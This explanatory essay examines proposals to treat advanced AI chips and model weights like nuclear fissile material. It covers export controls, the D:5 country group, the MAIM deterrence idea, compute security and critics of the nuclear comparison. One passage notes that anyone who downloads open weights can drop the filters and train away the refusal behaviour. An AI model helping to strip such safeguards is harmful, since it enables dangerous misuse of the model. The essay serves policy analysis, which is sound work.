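# Keeping advanced AI from rogue states and terrorists: the nonproliferation approach and its critics

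## What would it mean to treat AI like fissile material?

Nonproliferation policy limits how many actors hold a dangerous technology or its key inputs. Governments developed it for nuclear weapons after 1945 and later extended it to chemical and biological ones. Some strategists now want to extend it to advanced artificial intelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) liken AI chips, the specialised processors on which AI models run, to uranium. They argue that nations share an interest in keeping these chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They combine nonproliferation with economic competition and deterrence between great powers.

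The United States already restricts AI chip exports, though the countries it targets are not what most people would think of as "small pariah states." Understanding the debate over these rules requires some knowledge of the nuclear system, how people build and run AI models, and export law.

### How nuclear nonproliferation works

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium whose atoms split readily enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Getting it is the hard part of making a bomb. More than 99% of natural uranium is the wrong isotope, so a bomb-maker must either enrich it, usually in long cascades of centrifuges, or irradiate uranium in a reactor and extract plutonium from the spent fuel. Both routes require large plants and unusual equipment, and they usually take years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, counts roughly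 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for one bomb. Anyone who can account for the world's fissile material therefore knows a good deal about who could build a weapon.

The central agreement is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968. It is a bargain between "nuclear-weapon States" and all other parties. A nuclear-weapon State is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The other parties promise not to make or acquire them. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a claim to help from others in developing it, and every party undertakes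 to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The parties made the treaty permanent in 1995, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. Any party may also leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

Inspection helps enforce the promises. Under Article III, each state without nuclear weapons accepts IAEA safeguards on all the fissile material in its peaceful programme. The state declares its material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors check the physical stock against those accounts and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. The same article bars parties from supplying fissile material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards.

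The exporting countries also coordinate. After India's first nuclear test, in 1974, the main suppliers formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on a common list of sensitive goods and common conditions of sale, so that a buyer refused by one member cannot simply go to another. China, Russia and Belarus all belong to it, according to a footnote in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. So China and Russia, two of the chief targets of American chip controls, help control nuclear exports.

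All of this binds states, but terrorist groups cannot sign treaties. According to Ahlström's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, proliferation to non-state actors (terrorist groups, criminal groups or individuals acting without a government's authority) was not on the international agenda before September 2001, even though the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had attacked Tokyo with nerve agent in 1995. The UN Security Council addressed this omission on 28 April 2004 with *Resolution 1540*, which forbids states to support non-state actors who try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to pass and enforce laws against such attempts and to keep domestic controls that prevent the weapons from spreading. The vote was unanimous, and these duties are legally binding on all states because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, as the Arms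 Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* explains. They therefore apply even to states outside the NPT. The resolution created a committee to review how states carry it out, but no inspectorate. It makes each government responsible for what happens on its own territory, so its effectiveness is limited by the least careful government.

### Chips, compute and weights

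Few critics of the nuclear comparison reject it entirely. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find more differences than similarities, but they grant that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs. Nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, and AI needs AI chips, which are processors built for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. They estimated in 2024 that the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's compute, the processing power that such chips supply.

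Developers use compute both to train models and to run them. Training creates a model. A developer feeds it an enormous quantity of text and other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished weights to compute an answer to a question.

The difference in cost is very large. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for training at six operations per weight for each token, or word-fragment, of training data. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

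6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train the model. A single H100, working at about 40% of its peak speed, as is typical in large training runs, would have needed about 3,000 years. Running the model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token of output. That is less than a trillion operations, which an H100 can in principle do in about a thousandth of a second. The limit for the user is memory. Compressed to one byte per weight, the model occupies 405 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight H100s and 640 gigabytes of memory.

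Training a model like Llama 3.1 takes thousands of chips, a building to put them in and a great deal of electricity, all of which is hard to hide and fairly easy to ration. Using the model takes only one server and the file containing its weights. Anyone who has that file can copy it, run it and alter it. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, meaning that Meta lets anyone download its weights. Other developers keep their weights secret, and advocates of nonproliferation want to guard those weights as well as chips. Frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, now take far more compute to train than Llama 3.1 did, but training a model still takes far more resources than using it.

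### Export licences and what they cover

An export licence is a government's permission to sell a specific item abroad, in a set quantity, to a particular buyer for a particular use. Most American goods leave the country without one. When a licence is required, the chance of approval depends heavily on the standard officials apply. They weigh each application on its merits under case-by-case review, but under a presumption of denial they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. A flat policy of denial is stricter still. In October 2022 BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most applications to send the strongest AI chips to China. Exporters tend to treat such a presumption as a ban, since few will spend months on an application they expect to lose.

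Officials need a way to say which chips are strong. Their main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS takes the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, doubles it (each step counts as two operations), and multiplies the result by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so the last step makes it possible to compare a chip rated at 8 bits with one rated at 16. Nvidia rates the main data-centre version of the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a figure that already counts multiplications and additions separately:

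1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The 16-bit rating, about 989 trillion, gives the same answer. BIS ignores the doubled speeds that Nvidia also advertises, which assume that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. In October 2023, BIS set its main control threshold at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score.

US export controls also apply outside the United States. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. If a Malaysian company that lawfully bought H100s wants to sell them to a firm in China, it needs a US licence just as Nvidia would. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods, including chips, if American technology, software or factory equipment was used to make them. This rule matters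 because Nvidia designs the H100 in California but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, and a chip can go from Taiwan to an assembler and then to a customer without entering the United States. Since TSMC and its competitors rely on American tools, the rule covers nearly all advanced chips on paper.

A buyer also cannot avoid the licence requirement by opening an office in another country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Group D:5 country, wherever the company itself is located. BIS first imposed this requirement in November 2023.

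### Country Group D:5

The export regulations sort the world's countries into lettered groups, and D:5 is the group for countries under a US arms embargo. It is what the term "arms-embargoed state" refers to throughout. BIS's table of August 2026 marks 22 countries. One of them, Syria, has since dropped out, which leaves these 21:

Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

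The State Department decides which countries are under an arms embargo, and BIS copies the result into its Group D table. Where the two differ, the State Department's list prevails. Syria left the group on 1 October 2026, when the State Department ended its policy of refusing arms licences for Syria. Naharnet's *US removes Syria from arms export ban* (2026) describes the change as part of a months-long easing of sanctions on the new government in Damascus. Cambodia left the same way in November 2025. Three months later, BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) deleted the mark in the table, explaining that it had already ceased to have any effect. Ethiopia had no row in the table, but under the note beneath it, the country counted as embargoed until the State Department lifted the ban in 2026. Cyprus was in the group in the January 2024 edition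 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The State Department has suspended the embargo on Cyprus for a year at a time, most recently until 30 September 2026, so Cyprus stays out of the group only if the suspension is renewed.

The reasons for these changes have nothing to do with computing. The State Department credited Cambodia with a "diligent pursuit of peace and security", including cooperation against transnational crime. South Sudan was not put on the list out of concern about its data centres. When BIS used Group D:5 for its chip rules, it adopted an existing legal category whose membership shifts with American diplomacy. Haiti is in D:5, but Pakistan, which built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, is not. The closest thing in the regulations to an official list of "rogue states" is the much shorter Group E:1, "terrorist supporting countries". In August 2026 it consisted of Iran,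 North Korea and Syria, and that same month the Secretary of State rescinded Syria's designation.

### Three different targets

Under the actual rules, keeping AI from rogue states and terrorists involves three kinds of actor that have little in common.

China is by far the largest buyer of chips in D:5, a US export-control group. It designs AI chips, trains its own models and holds a large part of the world's compute. Hendrycks and his co-authors assign rival superpowers to the deterrence part of their strategy, yet US law puts China in the same group as Eritrea. Trying to slow a rival that already has the technology is more like the Western embargo on high technology for the Soviet bloc during the Cold War than like the NPT, which recognises China as one of five nuclear powers.

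Among the smaller embargoed states, Iran and North Korea have intelligence services, front companies and long practice in evading sanctions, but they depend on chips made elsewhere, and limiting their supply could plausibly keep them from training a frontier model. Russia is in a similar position despite having one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, because it still mostly buys its AI chips rather than making them. Many other embargoed states, such as Haiti and the Central African Republic, have no known ambition to train such a model.

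Non-state actors belong to no country group, so American law deals with them through lists of names. The Treasury Department maintains an embargo against designated terrorists and terrorist organisations, and BIS has its own controls on such persons. These lists can stop a sale only if the seller knows who is buying. A terrorist group also has little reason to import thousands of chips, because it is very unlikely to try to train a frontier model. It would want to use one that somebody else had trained, and a single server, owned or rented, may be enough for that.

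A limit on chips could slow China, prevent a smaller state from training frontier models at all, and make almost no difference to a terrorist cell. Stopping the cell would take something closer to UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every government to police its own companies and territory. China's cooperation would matter more to that effort than almost any other country's. It is unclear whether one policy can work against all three, since China is both its main target and a government whose help it needs.

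## What do advocates of AI nonproliferation propose?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in March 2025, is still the fullest statement of the nonproliferation idea. They reserve nonproliferation for terrorists and small pariah states, and propose deterrence for great powers. They also propose a programme of competitiveness at home to preserve the American industrial lead on which both policies depend.

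### Why great powers and rogue actors get different treatment

Deterrence relies on threats, so it needs an opponent that has something to lose and tends to weigh consequences. The governments in Washington, Beijing and Moscow fit that description. A terrorist cell may have no territory to retaliate against, and it may even want a violent response. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that great powers can be restrained by changing their intentions, but that restraining less predictable actors requires limiting their capabilities.

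Biological weapons are probably the clearest case. Hendrycks told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that they would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but less interesting to a superpower. An epidemic crosses borders, so a large state that started one would endanger its own people.

The argument from unpredictability is much stronger for terrorists than for pariah states. North Korea's rulers evidently want to stay in power, and they have not resumed full-scale war since 1953. Sabotage is also an option against such states. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare their form of deterrence to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Washington may still prefer to keep advanced AI from North Korea because punishing a nuclear-armed state is dangerous, but that reason has little to do with unpredictability.

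The proposed deterrent between great powers is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Its premise is that no major power would accept a rival building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because sole possession might let that rival dominate everyone else. Each power would threaten to sabotage the other's project by cyberattack or, as an escalation, by physical attack on data centres, whose size and heat make them hard to put underground. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a power threatens to act before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit,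 argues that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such critics that deterrence often works without precise lines. They point out that nobody has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although Washington has never specified exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response.

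The competitiveness pillar covers what the United States would do for its own industry. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time op-ed in which Hendrycks and Schmidt presented the strategy, calls reliance on Taiwan for AI chips "a glaring vulnerability" and urges more design and manufacturing at home. Nonproliferation also depends on this pillar, because a government can ration only the chips whose supply it controls. If Chinese factories caught up, buyers refused by Washington could go to them instead.

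### Compute security

The aim of compute security is to know where every high-end AI chip is and keep it from rogue actors. The measures track each chip throughout its life, much as IAEA inspectors track fissile material through declared stocks and transfers.

Before a sale, the seller would apply for a licence. American law already requires one for certain destinations and buyers, but Hendrycks and colleagues want licences for all high-end chips, so that officials have a record of each chip from the start. An owner who later resold a chip would have to notify the authorities. Otherwise the record would end with the first buyer, and a smuggler would need only one respectable customer willing to resell. Officials would also make end-use checks, visiting data centres to see whether the chips are there and whether the owner is using them as the licence specifies. Finally, owners would have to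 prove that they had disposed of broken or obsolete chips, so that they couldn't explain a missing chip simply by claiming to have scrapped it.

Records and inspections leave long gaps in monitoring, since an owner can move a chip the day after a visit. Advocates therefore also propose building controls into the chips. A chip could report its location, for example by exchanging timed signals with trusted servers. It could also require periodic authorisation, running for a set time and then stopping until it received a new permission code. Location reports would only help officials notice that a chip was missing, while an expired authorisation would make it useless to whoever took it. The op-ed in Time also mentions built-in limits on what high-end chips may do, and proposes giving federal agencies the authority to track and shut down illicit distribution routes.

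This register would have to be far more complete to stop a terrorist group from running a frontier model than to stop a state from training one. If it covered a million H100s and officials lost track of 1% of them, the missing 10,000 chips would be fewer than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 and would probably be scattered among many owners. But they would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, each able to run that model.

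### Information security

Information security means preventing the theft of a model's weights or the research secrets behind its training. Outsiders may hack in, but employees are at least as serious a worry, since they already have access and someone may bribe or threaten them. The usual defences are giving only a few vetted people access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the building. Because the weights can take up several hundred gigabytes, this limit can slow a theft enough for somebody to notice it.

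Hendrycks and colleagues want defences that would stop terrorists and disloyal insiders, but they call it implausible that companies could keep out a superpower. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as "remarkably lax" and think that fixing it would make the labs much less competitive. The labs also recruit worldwide, including from China, and clearance rules strict enough to exclude Chinese agents would exclude many of the researchers who build the models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how states could check an agreement to limit such research, also assumes that corporate security is unlikely to withstand well-resourced states.

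Hendrycks and Khoja also have a strategic reason not to seek the strongest possible security. MAIM works only if the great powers can observe and damage each other's AI projects, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening those projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Together, deterrence and nonproliferation require security that keeps terrorists out but leaves rival superpowers some way in.

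Such a level of security may not exist. The strategy ought to keep out North Korea, a small pariah state, but North Korean hackers are among the most skilled in the world. The FBI blames them for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. A company that had prepared only for terrorists might well lose its model weights to North Korea.

A superpower that stole AI technology would do less damage if it then kept that technology from others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* raises the possibility that a superpower would guard stolen secrets, which might lag behind the frontier anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China would have its own reasons to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

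### AI security and the ban on some open weights

AI security concerns the models that the public can use. When customers use a model over the internet, its weights stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can control how it is used. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen requests and answers with separate filters, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after the developer verified their identity. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a catalogue of measures for stopping or limiting AI development, lists this kind of controlled access for a limited set of users as "structured access".

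These safeguards stop working once a developer releases the model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters and can remove its tendency to refuse with a modest amount of further training. The developer cannot recall the copies. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose that no one release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

The ban leaves most open-weight models alone, so the test of a model's skill is very important. Someone must set a limit on skill in virology and test models against it before release. Even then, a model that scored just below the limit might cross it later if a user trained it further on biological data. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists two lines of research that might help. Developers could build models that run only on particular hardware, so that leaked weights would be of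 little use without it, or models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. If the second approach worked reliably, it would remove much of the case for a ban, since a model could keep its safeguards after release.

An American ban would also not bind foreign developers. The op-ed in Time opens with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, as a sign of how quickly China was catching up. No rule on American developers would have kept DeepSeek from publishing it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has replied to advocates of nonproliferation that restrictions can give people time to prepare for a dangerous capability but cannot keep it scarce.

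### Does the link between compute and capability justify controlling everyone's chips?

Advocates focus on chips because they believe compute largely determines how capable a model is. Hendrycks and colleagues put the correlation between compute and capability at more than 95%, citing studies by Ruan and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues, whose group included Hendrycks. Both groups combined the scores of many models on many tests into a measure of general capability, then compared it with the logarithm of the compute used in training.

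If the correlation is 0.95, compute accounts statistically for about 90% of the variation between the models:

0.95² ≈ 0.90

The relationship is very strong. It is also logarithmic, so equal gains in capability require equal multiples of compute. If a tenfold increase in compute raises capability by one step, halving a developer's compute sets it back only about a third of a step (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). To set it back a full step, a government must cut its compute to a tenth. A state that obtained 1,600 chips where Meta had 16,000 would be a full step behind, unless it was willing to train for ten times as long. Mild or leaky controls should therefore have little effect on what a determined developer can build, but severe ones should have a considerable effect.

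The correlation probably overstates the effect of compute somewhat, because developers improved their methods over the same years in which they bought more chips. Ruan and colleagues also found that families of models differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, so a skilled developer can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Even so, an embargoed state with a few hundred chips is very unlikely to train a frontier model, and the correlation is reasonable evidence for that.

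The compute in the correlation is what the developer spent on training. A group that downloads or steals the finished model needs none of that compute, so the correlation is not evidence about terrorists.

Chips still limit what a small user can do with a model. With more chips, a user can run more copies at once or run each copy longer on a problem. A criminal gang that wanted to run thousands of AI hackers against different targets at once would need a lot of hardware, so chip controls might reduce the scale of its campaign. But a few people looking for advice about a pathogen need only one copy. Stopping them depends almost entirely on secure weights, safeguards and the ban on releasing certain models, the parts of the strategy that the correlation does not support.

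### Where the idea came from and who has taken it up

Most of the components are older than *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) identifies the American chip controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of a de facto nonproliferation regime. Those controls targeted China, which Hendrycks and colleagues would deter rather than deny. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA to inspect the most powerful AI projects. Shevlane wrote about structured access in 2022, and Nevo and colleagues described how to secure model weights in 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly contributed the idea of combining these components and the rule for deciding which actors to deter and which to deny.

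When the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's organisation, responded with the same three pillars. Its submission, *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*, calls for a comprehensive licensing and notification regime for export-controlled AI chips, mandatory location verification and stronger enforcement. It also suggests that the AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test models, could concentrate on enforcing export controls. The administration's plan, published in July 2025, took up only part of this. It recommended exploring location verification, but also encouraged open-weight models and promised to promote exports of American AI to allies.

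Other writers have tried to turn a national policy into an international bargain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips. An international AI agency would provide the assurances needed to keep chips moving between members, a role much like the IAEA's under Article III of the NPT. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a possible mechanism, in which secure hardware attached to a chip could let its owner prove compliance with the conditions of an export licence. Governments could use it to check chips outside the member states and chips held by risky actors within them. Both schemes offer buyers more in return for accepting controls than the original strategy does, but they also need far more agreement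 between governments.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* extends nonproliferation from chips and weights to research itself. It warns that if states agreed to restrict certain kinds of AI research, someone could get an AI system to do the forbidden work. An agreement might therefore limit coding material to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. Nonproliferation in this form means that nobody, including the leading companies, should have the dangerous capability.

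Some American proposals from 2026 also extend the comparison with nuclear material to AI developers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give federal agencies and national laboratories six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels, modelled partly on how the Department of Energy classifies nuclear hazards. Riskier models would need stronger safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies to check them. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. The act would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed a covered system, and would ban the most dangerous systems. Neither proposal relies on telling trustworthy holders from rogue ones.

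Location verification could also help great powers check on each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists it, along with AI-assisted inspections of data centres, among the ways states could do this. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that such measures could eventually supplement espionage and sabotage as the basis of deterrence. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describe a joint effort by American and Chinese specialists on similar arrangements, though they open with the danger of a crisis between the two governments rather than terrorism.

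A year later, Hendrycks warned in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) about people inside the AI companies. He argues that some are utilitarians who imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. He has not withdrawn the earlier strategy, which is consistent with the new argument, but the people he now describes already lawfully possess the chips and weights.

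## How well does the comparison with nuclear material hold?

People who compare AI with nuclear material often conflate two claims, that AI chips resemble fissile material and that model weights do. Hendrycks and colleagues make only the first. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", but they liken weights to the recipe for a biological weapon, which nobody can take back once it is public. The comparison holds fairly well for chips, at least when the aim is to stop a state from training a frontier model, but poorly for weights, which are what a terrorist group would need.

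Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, scholars of military technology who have worked at the Pentagon, reject the comparison even for chips. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, and that its strategic value rises by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or does not. They also say that AI has no input as "excludable" (able to be kept from others by governments) as plutonium or enriched uranium.

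| Property | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Scarce, and mostly in nuclear-armed states | Millions in use, with more every year | None once copies circulate |
| Concentration of supply | About a dozen countries can enrich uranium | Single firms dominate some steps | A few frontier developers, but many publishers of open weights |
| Detection | Radiation and chemical traces | Easy for large clusters, hard for single servers | Very hard |
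| Copying | Impossible | Requires a chip factory | Almost free |
| Civil and military use | Enrichment level gives a measurable line | No clear line | No clear line, though developers can test for dangerous skills |
| Small or old quantities | One bomb's worth matters, and it keeps for centuries | A few can run a model but not train a frontier one | One copy is enough, and it keeps its skills |

### Scarcity and concentration

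Horowitz and Kahn overstate the difference when they contrast AI know-how, which people can copy indefinitely, with the "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials" of nuclear technology. Natural uranium is about as common as tin. The bottleneck is enriching it, which is an industrial process like chipmaking, and the know-how for such processes can leak. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan.

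Chips are easier to control than nuclear material by one measure, the number of suppliers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) reports that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in chipmaking have only one supplier. The Dutch company ASML is the sole maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

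Horowitz and Kahn accept that supply is concentrated but expect this to be temporary, because Chinese firms already have strong reasons to catch up and export controls add to them. They describe the nuclear regime as an "export cartel", which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They also cite reports of large-scale smuggling into China as evidence that chips are already getting past the controls.

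The critics are probably right that a cartel would eventually collapse, but it can be useful before then, and they themselves say that export controls give the controlling country a window of time. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution and propose several imperfect layers of defence. The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. They differ mainly over how long the window lasts and whether a nuclear-style regime is a sensible way to use it.

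A more serious difficulty, I think many readers will feel, lies in demand.

An essay in *Asterisk* magazine argues that only nine states have nuclear weapons mainly because most of the others weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against them. If so, controls on nuclear material are only part of the reason so few states have the weapons. By contrast, almost no government has decided against having AI, and companies want chips even more than governments do.

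The stock of chips is also very large. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a unit that converts other chips into the number of H100s with the same performance. That is over 900 times the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1:

15,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 940

Ownership is concentrated, which would help a regulator. Epoch AI, the research group behind these figures, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the remaining 29% is more than 4 million H100 equivalents, much of it outside the United States.

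### Detection

Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders cannot find them. They also do not leave the particles that IAEA inspectors look for when they wipe surfaces in a nuclear plant. Someone could hide an eight-chip server in an ordinary office, where it would draw about 10 kilowatts.

A frontier training run is another matter, and may be easier to spot than a secret enrichment plant. A centrifuge plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year can fit in a modest building and run on something like 100 kilowatts. Iran kept its plant at Fordow from inspectors until 2009. The 16,000 H100s that Meta used draw up to 700 watts each:

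16,000 × 700 watts ≈ 11 megawatts

That is a hundred times as much, not counting cooling, and today's largest clusters use far more. Satellites can usually find such a site but, as Sastry and colleagues point out, cannot show what is running inside it, so inspectors would still need the owner's cooperation.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic that an AI treaty could be verified through chips. He concludes that the main problems would be ones that negotiators managed in the nuclear case, provided that engineers develop inspection methods that protect the chip owner's data and software. Panda and McKeon (2026), who both come from nuclear policy, caution in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political.

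IAEA safeguards are meant to provide "timely detection" of missing material in quantities large enough for a weapon. The agency aims to notice within about a month if material that is nearly ready to use goes missing, because making a bomb from it takes time. The same logic could apply to AI chips, since a state that diverted thousands of them would need months to assemble a cluster and train a model.

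### Civil and military use

Klyman and Piliero regard the line between civil and military use as one of the great advantages of nuclear controls. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a weapon normally uses about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. The line is imperfect, because the same centrifuges can make both, and most of the enrichment work needed to reach 90% is done by the time the uranium reaches 5%. But AI has no comparable measure, and a model that helps chemists design medicines may also help someone design a nerve agent.

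This is Horowitz and Kahn's strongest point, because it concerns the harm that controls can do. Refusing an ordinary company highly enriched uranium does it no harm, but refusing it AI chips may do a great deal. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs, so a regulator who rationed all advanced chips to stop a few dangerous projects would mostly be restricting other work.

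Their other illustration, advanced degrees, is weaker because governments sometimes do restrict them. They write that AI may make it easier to acquire weapons of mass destruction, but so does having more physics PhDs, and "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons". Yet in 2016 the UN Security Council required all states to prevent the specialised training of North Koreans in subjects that could help their country's weapons programmes, including advanced physics and advanced computer simulation. Officials can leave a general-purpose technology mostly alone and still restrict a small part of it, if they can define that part. Hendrycks and colleagues attempt this with their limit on models that match an expert virologist.

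Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which set standards for technologies that are already widespread. Most of these standards work because manufacturers and airlines want approval, which terrorists do not. ICAO has nevertheless had security standards against hijacking since 1974. Each government applies them at its own airports, an arrangement closer to Resolution 1540 than to the NPT.

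### Whether a small or old quantity matters

Even a crude, old nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn observe that AI is more like aircraft carriers or combustion engines, whose value depends on how many a country has and how well they perform.

They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, because it could give whoever built it a lasting advantage, and then all that would matter is whether one had it. Advocates of nonproliferation can cite this possibility, but it adds little to the case for keeping AI from terrorists and small states, which are very unlikely to build superintelligence first.

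A better reply is that incomplete controls are more useful for chips than for nuclear material, because chips add capability gradually, with no equivalent of a critical mass. If a state secretly obtains 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about enough for a bomb, nuclear safeguards have failed. If a state wants 100,000 chips and smuggles in only 1,000, chip controls have mostly succeeded, because it is left with a weaker model. However, capability grows logarithmically with compute, so controls have to keep out most of the chips to make much difference.

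Chips also lose value as they age, whereas fissile material loses very little. By January 2026 the H100, launched in 2022, accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue, according to The Decoder. A chip that officials lost track of in 2023 is already poorly suited to frontier training, although the compute needed to reach any given capability is also falling.

For a terrorist, the value of AI may be closer to all-or-nothing, depending on whether the model can get its user past the steps where the plot would otherwise fail. A model that can do so will keep that ability long after newer ones have made it commercially worthless. It should become less useful for cyberattacks as defenders fix the flaws it can exploit, but human biology can't be updated like software, so an old model that can help with a biological attack can remain dangerous, as an old bomb can.

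### Why weights are a different case

The nearest nuclear equivalent to a file of weights is a weapon design, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Nuclear designs have proved surprisingly hard to keep secret. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design within about three years. This did little damage to nonproliferation, because a design is useless without fissile material. Sastry and colleagues write that in later cases, too, access to design information was often not enough to produce a weapon.

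Model weights are much more useful to someone who copies them than a weapon blueprint would be, because they contain the results of the expensive training. It is as if the blueprint came with most of the enrichment already done. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay according to which publicly releasing such a capability has "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world.

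In another respect, the comparison with nuclear material exaggerates the danger. A model is not a weapon, and someone who uses one to plan a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and some laboratory skill. Governments can still monitor the materials and equipment.

Timely detection, which makes sense for uranium and perhaps for chips, is of little help with weights. Over a connection carrying 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the 405-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 in about five and a half minutes:

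405 × 8 ÷ 10 = 324 seconds

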